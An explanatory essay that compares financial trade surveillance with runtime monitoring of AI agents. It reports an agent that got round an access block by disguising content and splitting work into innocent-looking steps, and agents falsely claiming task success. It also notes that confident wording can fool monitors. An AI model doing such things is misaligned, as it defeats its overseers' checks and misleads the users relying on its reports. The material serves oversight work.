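# Monitoring AI agents at runtime: lessons from financial trade surveillance

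## What is trade surveillance, and why compare AI agents with traders?

Trade surveillance is the automated and human review of orders and trades to find prohibited conduct, mainly market manipulation and trading on secret information. Stock exchanges have used computers for it since the 1960s. Brokers and regulators now do the same, and all of them have far more activity to check than their staff could look at.

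AI developers have recently run into a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to open files, run programs or send requests to other systems. A large company's agents can carry out tens of thousands of such tasks a day, so developers have begun to build agent monitors, which are systems (often AI models themselves) that review what the agents did. Finance has sixty years of experience with this kind of review, much of it unsuccessful. How much of that experience applies to AI agents is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how a market works.

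### Orders and the order book

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, which the sender may change or cancel before it trades. An exchange keeps the orders that are still waiting in an order book, ranked by price. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this:

| Price | Shares wanted (buy orders) | Shares offered (sell orders) |
|---|---|---|
| £10.04 | | 600 |
| £10.03 | | 400 |
| £10.02 | | 500 |
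| £10.00 | 500 | |
| £9.99 | 400 | |
| £9.98 | 600 | |

Nothing trades yet, because the highest price any buyer will pay (£10.00) is below the lowest price any seller will take (£10.02). Now a pension fund sends an order to buy 700 shares at up to £10.03. The exchange immediately matches it with the cheapest offers, 500 shares at £10.02 and 200 at £10.03. Whoever is offering 600 shares at £10.04 can wait for the next buyer or cancel the order. A cancelled order is not by itself a sign of wrongdoing. Market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices to buyers and sellers, cancel and replace their orders whenever a related price moves.

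### Spoofing, layering, wash trades and insider dealing

Other traders also watch the order book for signs of where the price is going, and a dishonest trader can exploit this habit.

In the table as it stood before the pension fund arrived, a trader with 1,000 shares to sell could immediately sell 500 at £10.00, 400 at £9.99 and the last 100 at £9.98, for a total of £9,994. Suppose the trader instead offers all 1,000 at £10.01, then enters three buy orders for 3,000 shares each at £9.99, £9.98 and £9.97, with no intention of buying any. Those orders raise the number of shares wanted from 1,500 to 10,500, against 2,500 offered. Other people, or their algorithms, conclude that demand is strong and the price is about to rise, and one of them buys the 1,000 shares at £10.01. The trader collects £10,010 and cancels the three buy orders. The deception has earned £16 more than selling immediately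 would have, so it pays only if the trader repeats it very often, which a computer can do.

This is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Because the trader used several orders at different prices, it is also layering, a form of spoofing. A wash trade misleads others because the same party is in effect both buyer and seller, perhaps through two accounts. The exchange publishes a trade of, say, 1,000 shares, although the shares haven't really changed owners.

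The UK Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), covers all of these schemes in general terms. (Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU. A 2023 Act provides for its revocation, which had not taken effect in the March 2024 text.) Under Article 12, manipulation includes any order or trade that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article expressly includes cancellations and algorithmic strategies, and it allows a defence for people who can show legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. This wording is based on the signal an order or trade gives, whereas spoofing is usually defined by intent. Both definitions are hard for surveillance staff to apply, because the exchange's computer records that someone cancelled orders for 9,000 shares but not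 why.

Insider dealing is trading on important information that is not yet public. Under Article 7 of the Market Abuse Regulation, the information must be precise and likely to move the price significantly if it came out. Suppose an employee learns that a rival is about to bid £13 a share for the company, and buys the 500 shares on offer at £10.02. That order looks the same as the pension fund's. Under Article 8, cancelling an order because of inside information also counts as insider dealing, even without a trade, as when an employee who has already put shares up for sale withdraws the offer on hearing of the bid.

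### Who watches, and what the law requires of them

A broker knows its clients and sees the orders they send through it. An exchange sees everything on its own order book, from every broker. A regulator can combine records from several exchanges.

Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation gives exchanges and brokers slightly different duties. Operators of exchanges and other trading venues must have effective systems to prevent and detect insider dealing and manipulation, including attempts, and must report orders and trades that could amount to either. Brokers and others who arrange or carry out trades professionally must also detect such orders and trades, but their duty to report begins once they have a reasonable suspicion. Both groups must report without delay to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets.

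A technical standard under the regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), requires firms to monitor all orders and transactions, whatever the type of client, and to audit and review their systems at least once a year. Firms may pay another company to analyse the data and produce the alerts, but they remain legally responsible and must keep enough expertise in-house to judge the quality of the service.

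In the United States, much of this work falls to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit body that oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, sets broad policy and supervises FINRA, while FINRA handles day-to-day oversight of the firms. FINRA also runs surveillance across markets on behalf of 26 self-regulatory bodies, which together operate 35 stock and options exchanges.

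The firms have their own duties under FINRA's *3110. Supervision*. Paragraph (d) requires each firm to review trades through a process reasonably designed to identify possible insider trading and manipulation, and to promptly investigate any trade it identifies. This is narrower than the UK standard because it covers only the firm's own accounts and those of its staff and certain relatives. The rule's general supervision requirements cover the firm's other business. Firms that do investment banking, and so tend to hold secrets about coming deals, must also send FINRA a written report on their internal investigations within ten business days of the end of each quarter. If an investigation finds a violation, they must report it separately within five business days of completing the investigation. To keep reviewers independent, Rule 3110 also requires firms to prohibit supervisors from supervising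 themselves or reporting to the people they supervise, and to justify any exception in writing.

### One alert, from the order to the regulator

Suppose the spoofing trader works through a London broker. Under UK rules, the broker and the exchange first have to capture what the trader did. The 2016 technical standard requires systems that allow analysis of every order placed, modified, cancelled or rejected, as well as every completed trade. The cancellations are essential here because a list of completed trades would contain only one unremarkable sale of 1,000 shares at £10.01.

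A program then compares the captured record with patterns the firm has set in advance. In this case, the pattern might be large orders on one side of the book, a trade on the other side, and quick cancellation of the large orders. A match produces an alert, which flags the activity for review but isn't yet an accusation.

Trained staff then do the first review, because the standard requires human analysis. Exchanges must have software that can replay the order book, so an analyst can watch the three buy orders arrive, the sale go through and the buy orders disappear. There may be an innocent explanation. If the account belonged to a market maker that cancelled orders on both sides of the book because an index had just moved, the analyst would close the alert and record the reason. The firm must keep its record of the analysis for five years, whether or not it reports anything. This is partly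 for the regulator's benefit, but old cases also help the firm refine its system and can reveal repeated behaviour that looks suspicious only in aggregate.

If the analyst finds no innocent explanation, they escalate the alert, passing it to someone with the authority to investigate or stop the activity. Suppose the investigator checks the client's trading on other days and finds forty similar episodes in a month, each with a genuine order on the opposite side. The firm now has a reasonable suspicion and must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR), which identifies the client and explains the grounds for suspicion. It may not delay the report to add further incidents or to send several reports together. It also should not forward computer alerts without reviewing them, because the reasonable-suspicion standard requires a judgment on each case.

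The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, or about fifteen per working day across the whole UK market. Of these, 3,124 were for insider dealing, 679 for manipulation and three for neither. The reports are suspicions, not findings of guilt, and the total doesn't show how many alerts firms closed without filing a report.

### From stock watch to machine learning

Exchanges built this process piece by piece, and for a long time data capture limited them. In August 1966 the New York Stock Exchange (1966) wrote to the SEC about the state of its automation. For real-time "stock watching", the exchange used a printer in its Floor Department to print out any stock that made a significant price movement, as soon as the trade report came in. A second program, running since November 1965, counted how often each stock moved outside a preset range per 500 and per 1,000 shares, and flagged about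 200 stocks a month for staff to examine.

So the computer could pick out stocks that looked odd, but not who had been trading them. The SEC wanted records that identified the brokers in each trade. The exchange replied that the clerks who recorded trades on the floor could not take on the extra work, citing an IBM specialist's opinion that a clerk could not record sales accurately while doing any other task. Surveillance in any depth would need a new market data system and new ways of capturing data, and the exchange declined to give a date.

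By 1985 the New York Stock Exchange was using a program called "automated search and match" to look for links between people who knew about a coming merger and people who had bought the shares (*NYSE Beefs Up Surveillance of Insider Trading*, *Los Angeles Times*, 1985). Its database was to hold the names of thousands of company officials, along with lawyers, bankers, accountants and printers, and personal details such as colleges, country clubs and postcodes. Investigations took seven months on average, and the exchange, which had 85 people in its surveillance division, hoped to halve that. A vice president of the exchange claimed that it already caught all but a "small percentage" of insider trading. The article reported no measurement to support this, and it is hard to see how the exchange could have made one.

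Once trading moved onto computers, it became much easier to record, and surveillance turned into a software product. SMARTS, the best-known early example, grew out of the finance academic Michael Aitken's work in Australia in the 1990s. It included a tool for replaying a market's entire order flow. The exchange group NASDAQ OMX bought SMARTS in 2010.

FINRA combines data from its own reporting systems with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of US stock and options orders. It runs a set of surveillance "patterns" over the combined data, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, and in 2025 it merged its separate insider trading platform into the same system. In *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, wrote that machine learning became necessary because spreadsheets and similar tools were no longer adequate as volumes soared and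 trading spread over dozens of venues. Many of FINRA's surveillance algorithms now use AI, including deep learning. When an algorithm finds something, people at FINRA investigate further or, if the matter is outside its jurisdiction, refer it to the SEC or another agency.

### How much there is to watch

FINRA measures its workload in market events, a term it says covers orders, modifications, cancellations and trades. The imaginary spoofer above therefore generated at least eight market events to sell one batch of shares. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the daily averages for 2020 to 2024, and the annual report adds 2025.

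| Year | Average market events per day (billions) | Referrals to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315.4 | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 336.6 | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521.0 | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546.1 | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716.0 | 1,369 |
| 2025 | 884.9 | 1,729 |

For comparison, FINRA reported 66.7 billion "electronic records" a day for 2018, the highest figure up to then, though that may not be quite the same measure. The 2025 referral figure also comes from a different publication than the earlier ones, and FINRA may have counted referrals slightly differently.

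Volume nearly tripled in five years, while referrals rose and fell without a clear trend. Much of the growth could be algorithms revising their quotes more often, which adds events without adding schemes, and the number of referrals may depend as much on how many cases staff can handle as on how many exist. The drop in referrals relative to volume therefore doesn't show that traders became more honest. At roughly 250 trading days a year, 2025 produced about 220 trillion events, or one referral for every 130 billion. Even if the average case involved a million events, and allowing for the cases FINRA pursued itself, suspicious events would be a tiny fraction of the total.

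### An agent monitor at work

In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents, the AI agents that write and change software for its staff (reported in Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). These agents are a sensitive case because they can access some company systems, can inspect the code and documentation of the safeguards around them, and might in some cases try to change those safeguards.

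The monitor was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. It analyses the trajectory, which is the full record of one agent run. In a standard deployment, that includes messages from the user and the developer, the agent's replies, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), every call it made to a software tool and everything the tool returned. The monitor looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules. It does this within 30 minutes of the session ending, and assigns each suspicious case a category and a severity level before sending it to people. OpenAI would like to cut the delay, and a fast enough monitor could eventually check actions before they take effect.

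Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly from bespoke or local setups. However, 0.1% of ten million trajectories would still be 10,000, and because they come mostly from unusual setups, they are not a random sample of the company's work.

Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent deliberately pursues its own hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations, or six or seven a day, raised alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff provoke bad behaviour on purpose. The alerts went to two specialist teams, one for safety oversight and one for security incidents. Tarre gives no figure for alerts of lower severity, so the full load on reviewers is unclear.

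The monitor mostly detected agents that were too ready to work around restrictions to achieve the user's goal, especially when the wording of the request encouraged this. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the block, disguising suspicious content and splitting the work into steps that each looked harmless, before it settled on an approach within the rules. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions to the agent. After it rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI found no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

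OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison shows little about how well the monitor catches conduct that an agent has concealed. The monitor also had a perfect score in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects. OpenAI could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate in open-ended real traffic, meaning the share of misconduct that raises no alert. The New York Stock Exchange was in much the same position in 1985, though it was less frank about it than OpenAI.

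Someone who works in trade surveillance would recognise most of this arrangement. Software captures the activity, a program picks out a small part of it, people review that part and a specialist team investigates what remains. Only the last step in trade surveillance, the report to an outside regulator, has no counterpart in Tarre's account. Agents differ from traders in ways that matter a good deal for some of the lessons. But in both settings the actions are fast and very numerous, few of them appear to be prohibited, and only a handful of people can judge them. Those people see almost nothing except what an automated system selects.

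## How does an alert decide what to flag?

Most trade surveillance alerts are rules with numerical thresholds. Someone at the firm describes how a scheme appears in the order records and chooses a threshold for each quantity in the description. Software then flags any activity that reaches all of the thresholds.

Layering suits this approach because the usual description of it (cancelled orders on one side, a genuine trade on the other, a short period) is almost a rule already. A settlement document from IEX, a US stock exchange, describes it in those terms but doesn't specify the number of orders, their size or the length of the period, so the firm has to decide those.

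### A layering alert, step by step

Whenever an account sells shares, the program looks for buy orders that the same account cancelled within W seconds after the sale. (For purchases, it looks for cancelled sell orders.) It raises an alert if there are at least n of these orders and they add up to at least k times the normal depth, which is the number of shares usually waiting on that side of the book. The size condition is a substitute for direct evidence of intent, because orders that together are several times the normal depth are likely to mislead other traders.

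Here is an invented log for a share with a normal depth of 1,500 on each side.

| Account | Buy orders entered | Sale | Buy orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00, three of 3,000 shares | 10:00:09, 1,000 shares | 10:00:12 |
| B | 10:05:00, four of 800 shares | 10:05:40, 300 shares | 10:05:41 |
| C | 10:10:00, two of 6,000 shares | 10:10:30, 1,000 shares | 10:11:15 |
| D | 10:20:00, one of 2,000 shares | 10:20:10, 500 shares | 10:20:40 |

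Account A belongs to the spoofer from the earlier example, who cancelled three orders totaling 9,000 shares, or 6 times normal depth, three seconds after the sale. Account B belongs to a market maker that withdrew its quotes on both sides because an index had just fallen. Its four buy orders totaled about 2.1 times normal depth. Account C belongs to a second spoofer, who used two orders (8 times normal depth) and waited 45 seconds to cancel them. Account D belongs to an asset manager that sold for one fund and changed its mind about buying for another.

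| n (orders) | k (times normal depth) | W (seconds) | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | A, B |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | A, C |
| 1 | 1 | 60 | A, B, C, D |

Small changes to the thresholds can change which accounts the alert flags. Raising n from 3 to 4 makes it miss the first spoofer, and lowering k from 3 to 2 makes it also flag an innocent market maker. The thresholds also interact. If a firm only lowers n to 2, the alert still misses account C because its cancellations came too late. If the firm only lengthens W to 60, the alert misses C because it used only two orders. The alert catches C only if both change, so a firm that tested one threshold at a time could conclude that neither n nor W mattered.

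The setting in the table's seventh row makes no mistakes, but only because the log is tiny and its author knew who was guilty. A real firm has thousands of innocent accounts for every spoofer, so a slightly looser setting can add many false positives. The firm could add a condition that ignores accounts that cancel on both sides at once. This would stop the alert from flagging the market maker, but spoofers could then disguise themselves by cancelling on both sides too.

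### Looking backwards for insider dealing

An alert for insider dealing has to work backwards from a later event, because the order itself looks ordinary. Firms often use price-sensitive news, a significant price move or both as the trigger, according to the FCA's market conduct newsletter, *Market Watch 79* (2024). The program then checks who traded in the profitable direction during a set time before the event, called the lookback period.

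Suppose the employee who knew about the £13 takeover bid bought 500 shares at £10.02, nine days before the announcement, and the price then jumped to £12.80. An alert for price moves of 10% would trigger. It would miss the employee's purchase if its lookback period were 24 hours, while a 14-day period would flag that purchase along with all others in the fortnight, including the pension fund's purchase of 700 shares.

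The firm could shorten this list by setting a minimum profit, but a minimum of £1,500 would exclude the insider, who has gained £1,390, and keep the pension fund, which has gained £1,944. If the alert counts only realised profits, the insider can also avoid it by delaying the sale.

Firms differ widely in these settings. The FCA's *Market Watch 73* (2023) covers a review of nine firms that let clients bet on share prices without owning the shares. Their lookback periods ranged from 24 hours to 30 days, and two did not count both realised and unrealised profits. The FCA thought most of the firms' insider dealing alerts were largely effective, whatever the method, but warned that short lookback periods and ignoring unrealised profits could hide abuse. One firm reviewed all of a client's trading before an event, including trades that had not raised an alert. This makes the exact thresholds less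 important, but only for events that someone is already reviewing.

The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022) criticised a small number of firms for using a 24-hour look-back period in their insider dealing alerts without considering how long the inside information might have existed. Bidders can spend weeks preparing a takeover, and some people know about it throughout.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit every instrument

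In the same newsletter, the FCA described firms that used one setting for very different instruments, such as shares on AIM (London's market for smaller companies), shares in the FTSE 100 index of large companies, government bonds and corporate bonds. The size of a notable price move usually differs between them.

Suppose the government bond's price typically moves 0.3% a day, the FTSE 100 share's 1.5% and the AIM share's 5%. With a single threshold of 5%, the AIM share raises alerts on ordinary days and the bond almost never does. Lowering the threshold to 1% makes the bond alert useful, but both shares then raise alerts most days. A better rule would be to set each threshold at three times the typical move, which gives 0.9% for the bond, 4.5% for the FTSE 100 share and 15% for the AIM share.

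The layering alert does part of this, because k is a multiple of normal depth. But n and W are fixed, and ten seconds is a long time for a busy share and a very short time for a bond that trades twice a week. Depth also changes during the day. In Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop 'Mini Manipulation'* (2018), Gene DeMaio of FINRA said that manipulators were targeting even some of the most heavily traded shares during their quiet periods. Some firms had assumed that nobody could manipulate a share above a certain trading volume, but FINRA had seen it happen.

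The FCA found that some other firms were not monitoring all cancelled and amended orders, a problem that no choice of n would fix.

A firm that tailors its alert settings to twenty types of instrument has twenty sets of numbers to justify, test and update, and more places to make a coding error. The FCA encourages tailoring but acknowledges that it may increase the operational risk of individual alerts. It asked nine investment banks how they tested one type of alert. Most ran some kind of test each year, and about half concentrated on the parameters.

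Regulators are still finding badly chosen thresholds. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set thresholds too low, too high or unsuited to the type of security, and firms that failed to reconsider their thresholds when their business, their customers or the market changed. The FCA's priorities for 2026 also mention ineffective calibration, according to Reed Smith's *FCA outlines focus areas for buy side and sell side firms*.

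### SpeedRoute and the seven orders

SpeedRoute, a US broker that routes other brokers' share orders to exchanges and other trading venues, paid $310,000 in an early settlement over its surveillance. At the time, it was routing about 10 million orders a day, and one employee reviewed them manually, according to FX News Group's *SpeedRoute to pay $310,000 fine for failure to identify potentially manipulative activity*. The parameters the firm did set excluded some wash trades, spoofing and layering, which usually involve small orders, according to FinanceFeeds' *SpeedRoute*.

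In 2025 two regulators, including FINRA, penalised SpeedRoute again. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SpeedRoute for alleged rule violations* reports that from August 2017 to October 2020, the firm's alert for layering and spoofing required at least seven potentially layered open orders, although traders can layer with fewer. The spoofer in account A used three, so the alert would have missed the scheme even if the trader had repeated it forty times a month for three years.

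Until December 2019, the wash trade alert left out shares traded outside the exchanges, even though SpeedRoute's clients traded them. It also could not detect wash trades in which only part of an order was filled.

Despite the high threshold, the system produced thousands of alerts a month. Except for three months in 2021, SpeedRoute assigned one employee to review them, alongside other compliance work. The person who did this from August 2019 to June 2021 had never reviewed alerts for manipulation before and received no training in recognising it. Reviews fell weeks or months behind, and some never happened.

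SpeedRoute responded by adding a second threshold. From December 2019, it reviewed alerts only if a client had triggered at least three in one security in a day, or six in a week. This threshold applied to layering alerts until August 2021 and to spoofing alerts until March 2022. So for most of 2020, a client could have seven layered orders open twice in one day without anyone reviewing them. A client could also avoid review by spreading the activity over several securities.

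Reviewers often poorly investigated the alerts that did reach them. Until at least August 2021, they did not look for patterns across alerts, such as two traders who repeatedly traded with each other. They often accepted vague explanations from clients. They also closed spoofing and layering alerts if the security had recently been in the news, although recent news has no bearing on whether somebody was spoofing.

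FINRA fined the firm $300,000 for these failings and for others in its financial risk controls and its anti-money-laundering programme. In a separate case, *In the Matter of SpeedRoute LLC* (2025), the SEC imposed a $600,000 penalty on SpeedRoute for failing to report suspicious transactions between 2020 and 2023. SpeedRoute settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's order shows that SpeedRoute's alerts fell well short of its own policy. The policy named spoofing, layering and wash trading as particular concerns, and adopted a published list of warning signs. One of these was a client whose orders made up a large share of a day's trading in a low-priced security, but the system had no alert for it. One client sold more than 69 million shares in 13 securities. The authorities later suspended trading in seven of them because of doubts about the companies' COVID-19 claims.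 In another security, the same client accounted for over 21% of the volume on a day when the price rose more than 77%. SpeedRoute investigated none of this trading. The policy also required staff to review every alert, but they reviewed only a sample.

SpeedRoute's threshold of seven was too high, but lowering it to three would have sent more alerts to a reviewer who was already months behind. A firm that wants a lower threshold has to pay for more reviewers or describe the conduct more selectively.

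### From written rules to learned models

FINRA tried the second option. In January 2022 it announced that it had turned 11 of its rule-based patterns for market manipulation into eight deep-learning models. Susan Tibbs, who was in charge of manipulation surveillance, and C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, explained the project in the FINRA podcast *Deep Learning* (2022).

A deep-learning model passes data through a network of simple calculating units. During training, the software adjusts the weight of each connection until the network's output matches the labels people have given to a set of examples. People don't have to choose n, k and W, but with most such models they still have to set the minimum score that raises an alert.

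FINRA's team presented the order data as charts. Chow reasoned that if a person could see from a chart why the activity was suspicious, image-recognition technology could learn to detect it too. Accounts A and C would look much alike on a chart, because in both a block of buy orders appears, a sale goes through and the block disappears, but a rule with n set at 3 treats them as completely different. The charts also helped the analysts, who still review everything the models flag.

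Labelled examples were scarce for some kinds of manipulation, so the data scientists had to search for more or construct them. Chow admitted that the first version of every model was imperfect but expected the models to improve as labels accumulated. Analysts review the output, then meet the data scientists to propose examples to add or remove, and the team retrains the model. Tibbs did not expect FINRA ever to automate this. Reviewers can easily correct false positives this way, but they never see the cases that a model missed. Exchanges, brokers and other regulators send FINRA some of those cases as examples of suspicious trading. Staff can now add each new example to the training data, whereas under the old system they had to work out how to rewrite a rule to cover it.

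It is harder to show that a neural network works than to show that a rule does. A tester can check a rule by reading it and confirming that the code matches. A neural network has no readable rule to compare with the code, so the tester has to try it on labelled cases that were not used to train it. Labelled cases are already scarce, and setting some aside for testing leaves fewer for training. Brokers have the same difficulty with AI models in general. Their compliance, audit and risk staff usually want to understand a model before the firm deploys it, according to FINRA's *Key Challenges*.

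A model that works can also stop working when its data changes. FINRA had to train its models on older records because the Consolidated Audit Trail was not yet reliable enough. When FINRA moved the models to the audit trail's data, their output changed and the team had to adjust them.

FINRA has said little since about how accurate the models are. In another podcast, *MRTS 2.0* (2024), FINRA announced a team to develop and fine-tune its surveillance. Cook (2025) wrote about FINRA's use of AI but gave no accuracy figures. In a FINRA podcast (2026), Sam Draddy, who oversees its market abuse teams, said FINRA was creating a platform that would let staff adjust surveillance patterns daily, weekly or monthly. Draddy was confident that FINRA was winning its "arms race" with manipulators. The evidence offered was that investigations that once took six to eight months now take less than half as long.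 That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how much manipulation the models miss.

### The same choice for AI agents

A developer who wants to monitor agents has similar options. The simplest is a rule that flags single actions, such as deleting a database or opening a file of passwords. Such a rule takes little computing power and is easy to check. But it may flag an agent that has a good reason to open the file, and it can miss harm done through a series of steps that each look innocent.

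A rule on sequences is closer to the layering alert. It might flag an agent that receives at least three refusals for the same resource and then, within ten minutes, reaches it by another route. This could catch an agent like the one at OpenAI that tried several ways around a block. The rule shares the layering alert's weaknesses. If it required seven refusals, it would miss an agent that got through on the fourth attempt. A single setting would not suit every agent, since a coding agent may meet refusals all day while it tests software, but an agent that answers billing questions should meet very few.

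The developer could instead train a small classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled trajectories to tell one kind from another. FINRA did roughly this, and the approach needs the same supply of examples.

Finally, the developer can give the trajectory to a general-purpose AI model and ask it to judge what happened. OpenAI's internal monitor works this way. An AI judge needs no labelled examples, and it can apply a policy written in ordinary language to conduct that nobody anticipated. But it is the slowest and most expensive option, and it can judge poorly.

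### A small classifier against AI judges

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares small classifiers with AI judges at detecting false successes, where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. The definition doesn't depend on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, much as the Market Abuse Regulation focuses on the signal an order gives.

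The main data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Advani collected 9,876 trajectories from eight families of AI models. The benchmark automatically checks the final state of the system, and 1,730 trajectories failed this check. Advani searched their closing messages for phrases that claim success or admit failure, and classed 616 as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with this method for 91.5% of a sample of 200 trajectories.

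The classifier was very simple by current standards. It counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to the distinctive ones and passed the results to a set of decision trees. Advani compared it with five AI models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each was tried with five kinds of prompt, including a checklist and an instruction to review the trajectory step by step. The strongest judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message.

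Advani then asked how many false successes each method would find if people could review only the most suspicious 5%, 10% or 20% of trajectories.

| Share of trajectories flagged | Found by the classifier | Found by the strongest AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

These figures make the judge look worse than it was, because the two methods had different test sets. About 7% of the classifier's test cases were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. With only 10% of all cases flagged, even a perfect judge could find no more than about 22% of the false successes in its test set. Adjusting the judge's result to the classifier's mix of cases gives roughly 15%, so most of the gap remains. The precision figures at this flag rate, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, are not comparable for the same reason.

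A fairer measure is how often each method gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would get 50%. The classifier reached 83% on tasks that were not in its training data, and the best judge reached 64%. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

Confident language seems to have raised the judges' ratings. Three of the judges rated trajectories that ended with a claim of success as much more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, even when the claim was false.

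The classifier performed almost as well when it was trained without the closing messages, which suggests that it had not merely learned the phrases that Advani used for labelling. Advani also ran a second test on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. In this test, Advani took the label from a status that the agent wrote to a database, and the classifier received only the sequence of calls to the apps. False successes tended to contain many calls that looked up information and few that changed anything. The classifier scored 95% on the same kind of measure, and the best judge scored 54%. However, the test contained only failed tasks, so it shows that the classifier can tell false claims of success from honest admissions of failure, but not that it can find false claims among mostly successful tasks.

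The classifier also has calibration problems. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 67%. A similar, simpler classifier recovered to between 79% and 83% with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. In a preliminary test, rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20 to 25% of cases. All five judges are older than the GPT-5.4 Thinking model in OpenAI's monitor, so newer judges may do better.

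For important tasks, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the system's records. If an agent reports a refund, a simple rule can look for it in the database. This is more reliable than reading the transcript, but it works only when the claim is specific and the system records that kind of action.

The result also depends on how common false success is. Advani had 616 examples, which was plenty to train on. OpenAI's monitor found no real case of the most serious misconduct, so a classifier for it would have only invented cases to learn from. An AI judge can at least run without examples. The two methods also make somewhat different mistakes, and a blend of three parts classifier to one part judge raised the score on tau2-bench from 83.4% to 85.5%.

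## When should a control block an action instead of flagging it afterwards?

The alerts described so far come from detectors, which are rules or models that examine actions already taken. A detector can only help people respond to the first harmful action, not stop it. Financial firms therefore also use gates, which check each order before it reaches the market and can reject it.

Suppose someone at the pension fund means to buy 700 shares but types 700,000 and forgets to set a maximum price. A detector might raise an alert a second later, after the fund has bought every share on offer at steadily worse prices. A gate with a limit of 50,000 shares would reject the order, delaying the fund by only a few seconds. But it would also reject an order from a bigger fund that really wants 60,000 shares. Such false positives stop legitimate business, whereas a detector's mostly waste a reviewer's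 time.

Another common gate is self-trade prevention, which stops an order from trading against another order from the same account or firm. Nasdaq's version, called anti-internalization, is meant to prevent accidental trades within one firm, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Streamlines Stock Quote Rules for Brokers and Dealers*. Firms also have kill switches, which cancel waiting orders all at once in an emergency but cannot reverse completed trades.

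### What the US and EU rules require

The main US text is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a client or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that look like duplicates or exceed limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period. Limits over a period matter because a client could split an order for 700,000 shares into 70 orders of 10,000 each.

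The rule also covers detectors, requiring that surveillance staff immediately receive reports of completed trades. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its checks, although it can hand some of them to a client that is also a registered broker. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

The EU's equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm, RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), is more specific about timing.

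| When it operates | Control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before an order reaches the market | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages | The system blocks or cancels the order |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Throttle on the trading strategy | The system disables the strategy until a designated employee re-enables it |
| Within five seconds of an event | Real-time alerts for disorderly trading | Staff respond, if necessary by withdrawing from the market |
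| By the next trading day | Surveillance alerts for manipulation | Staff investigate and may report to the regulator |
| In an emergency | Kill switch | The firm cancels any or all of its waiting orders |

RTS 6 also requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, the firm could only stop one faulty algorithm by cancelling every order. The firm may override a gate only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

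Neither text sets the actual limits, and firms differ in how well they choose and manage them. In 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) concluded a joint review with national regulators. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA (2026) then issued non-binding guidance for supervisors that distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, from soft blocks, which warn the trader before submission. Hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks are strongly recommended, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

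### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, even though it had controls that could block orders and staff watching a monitoring screen.

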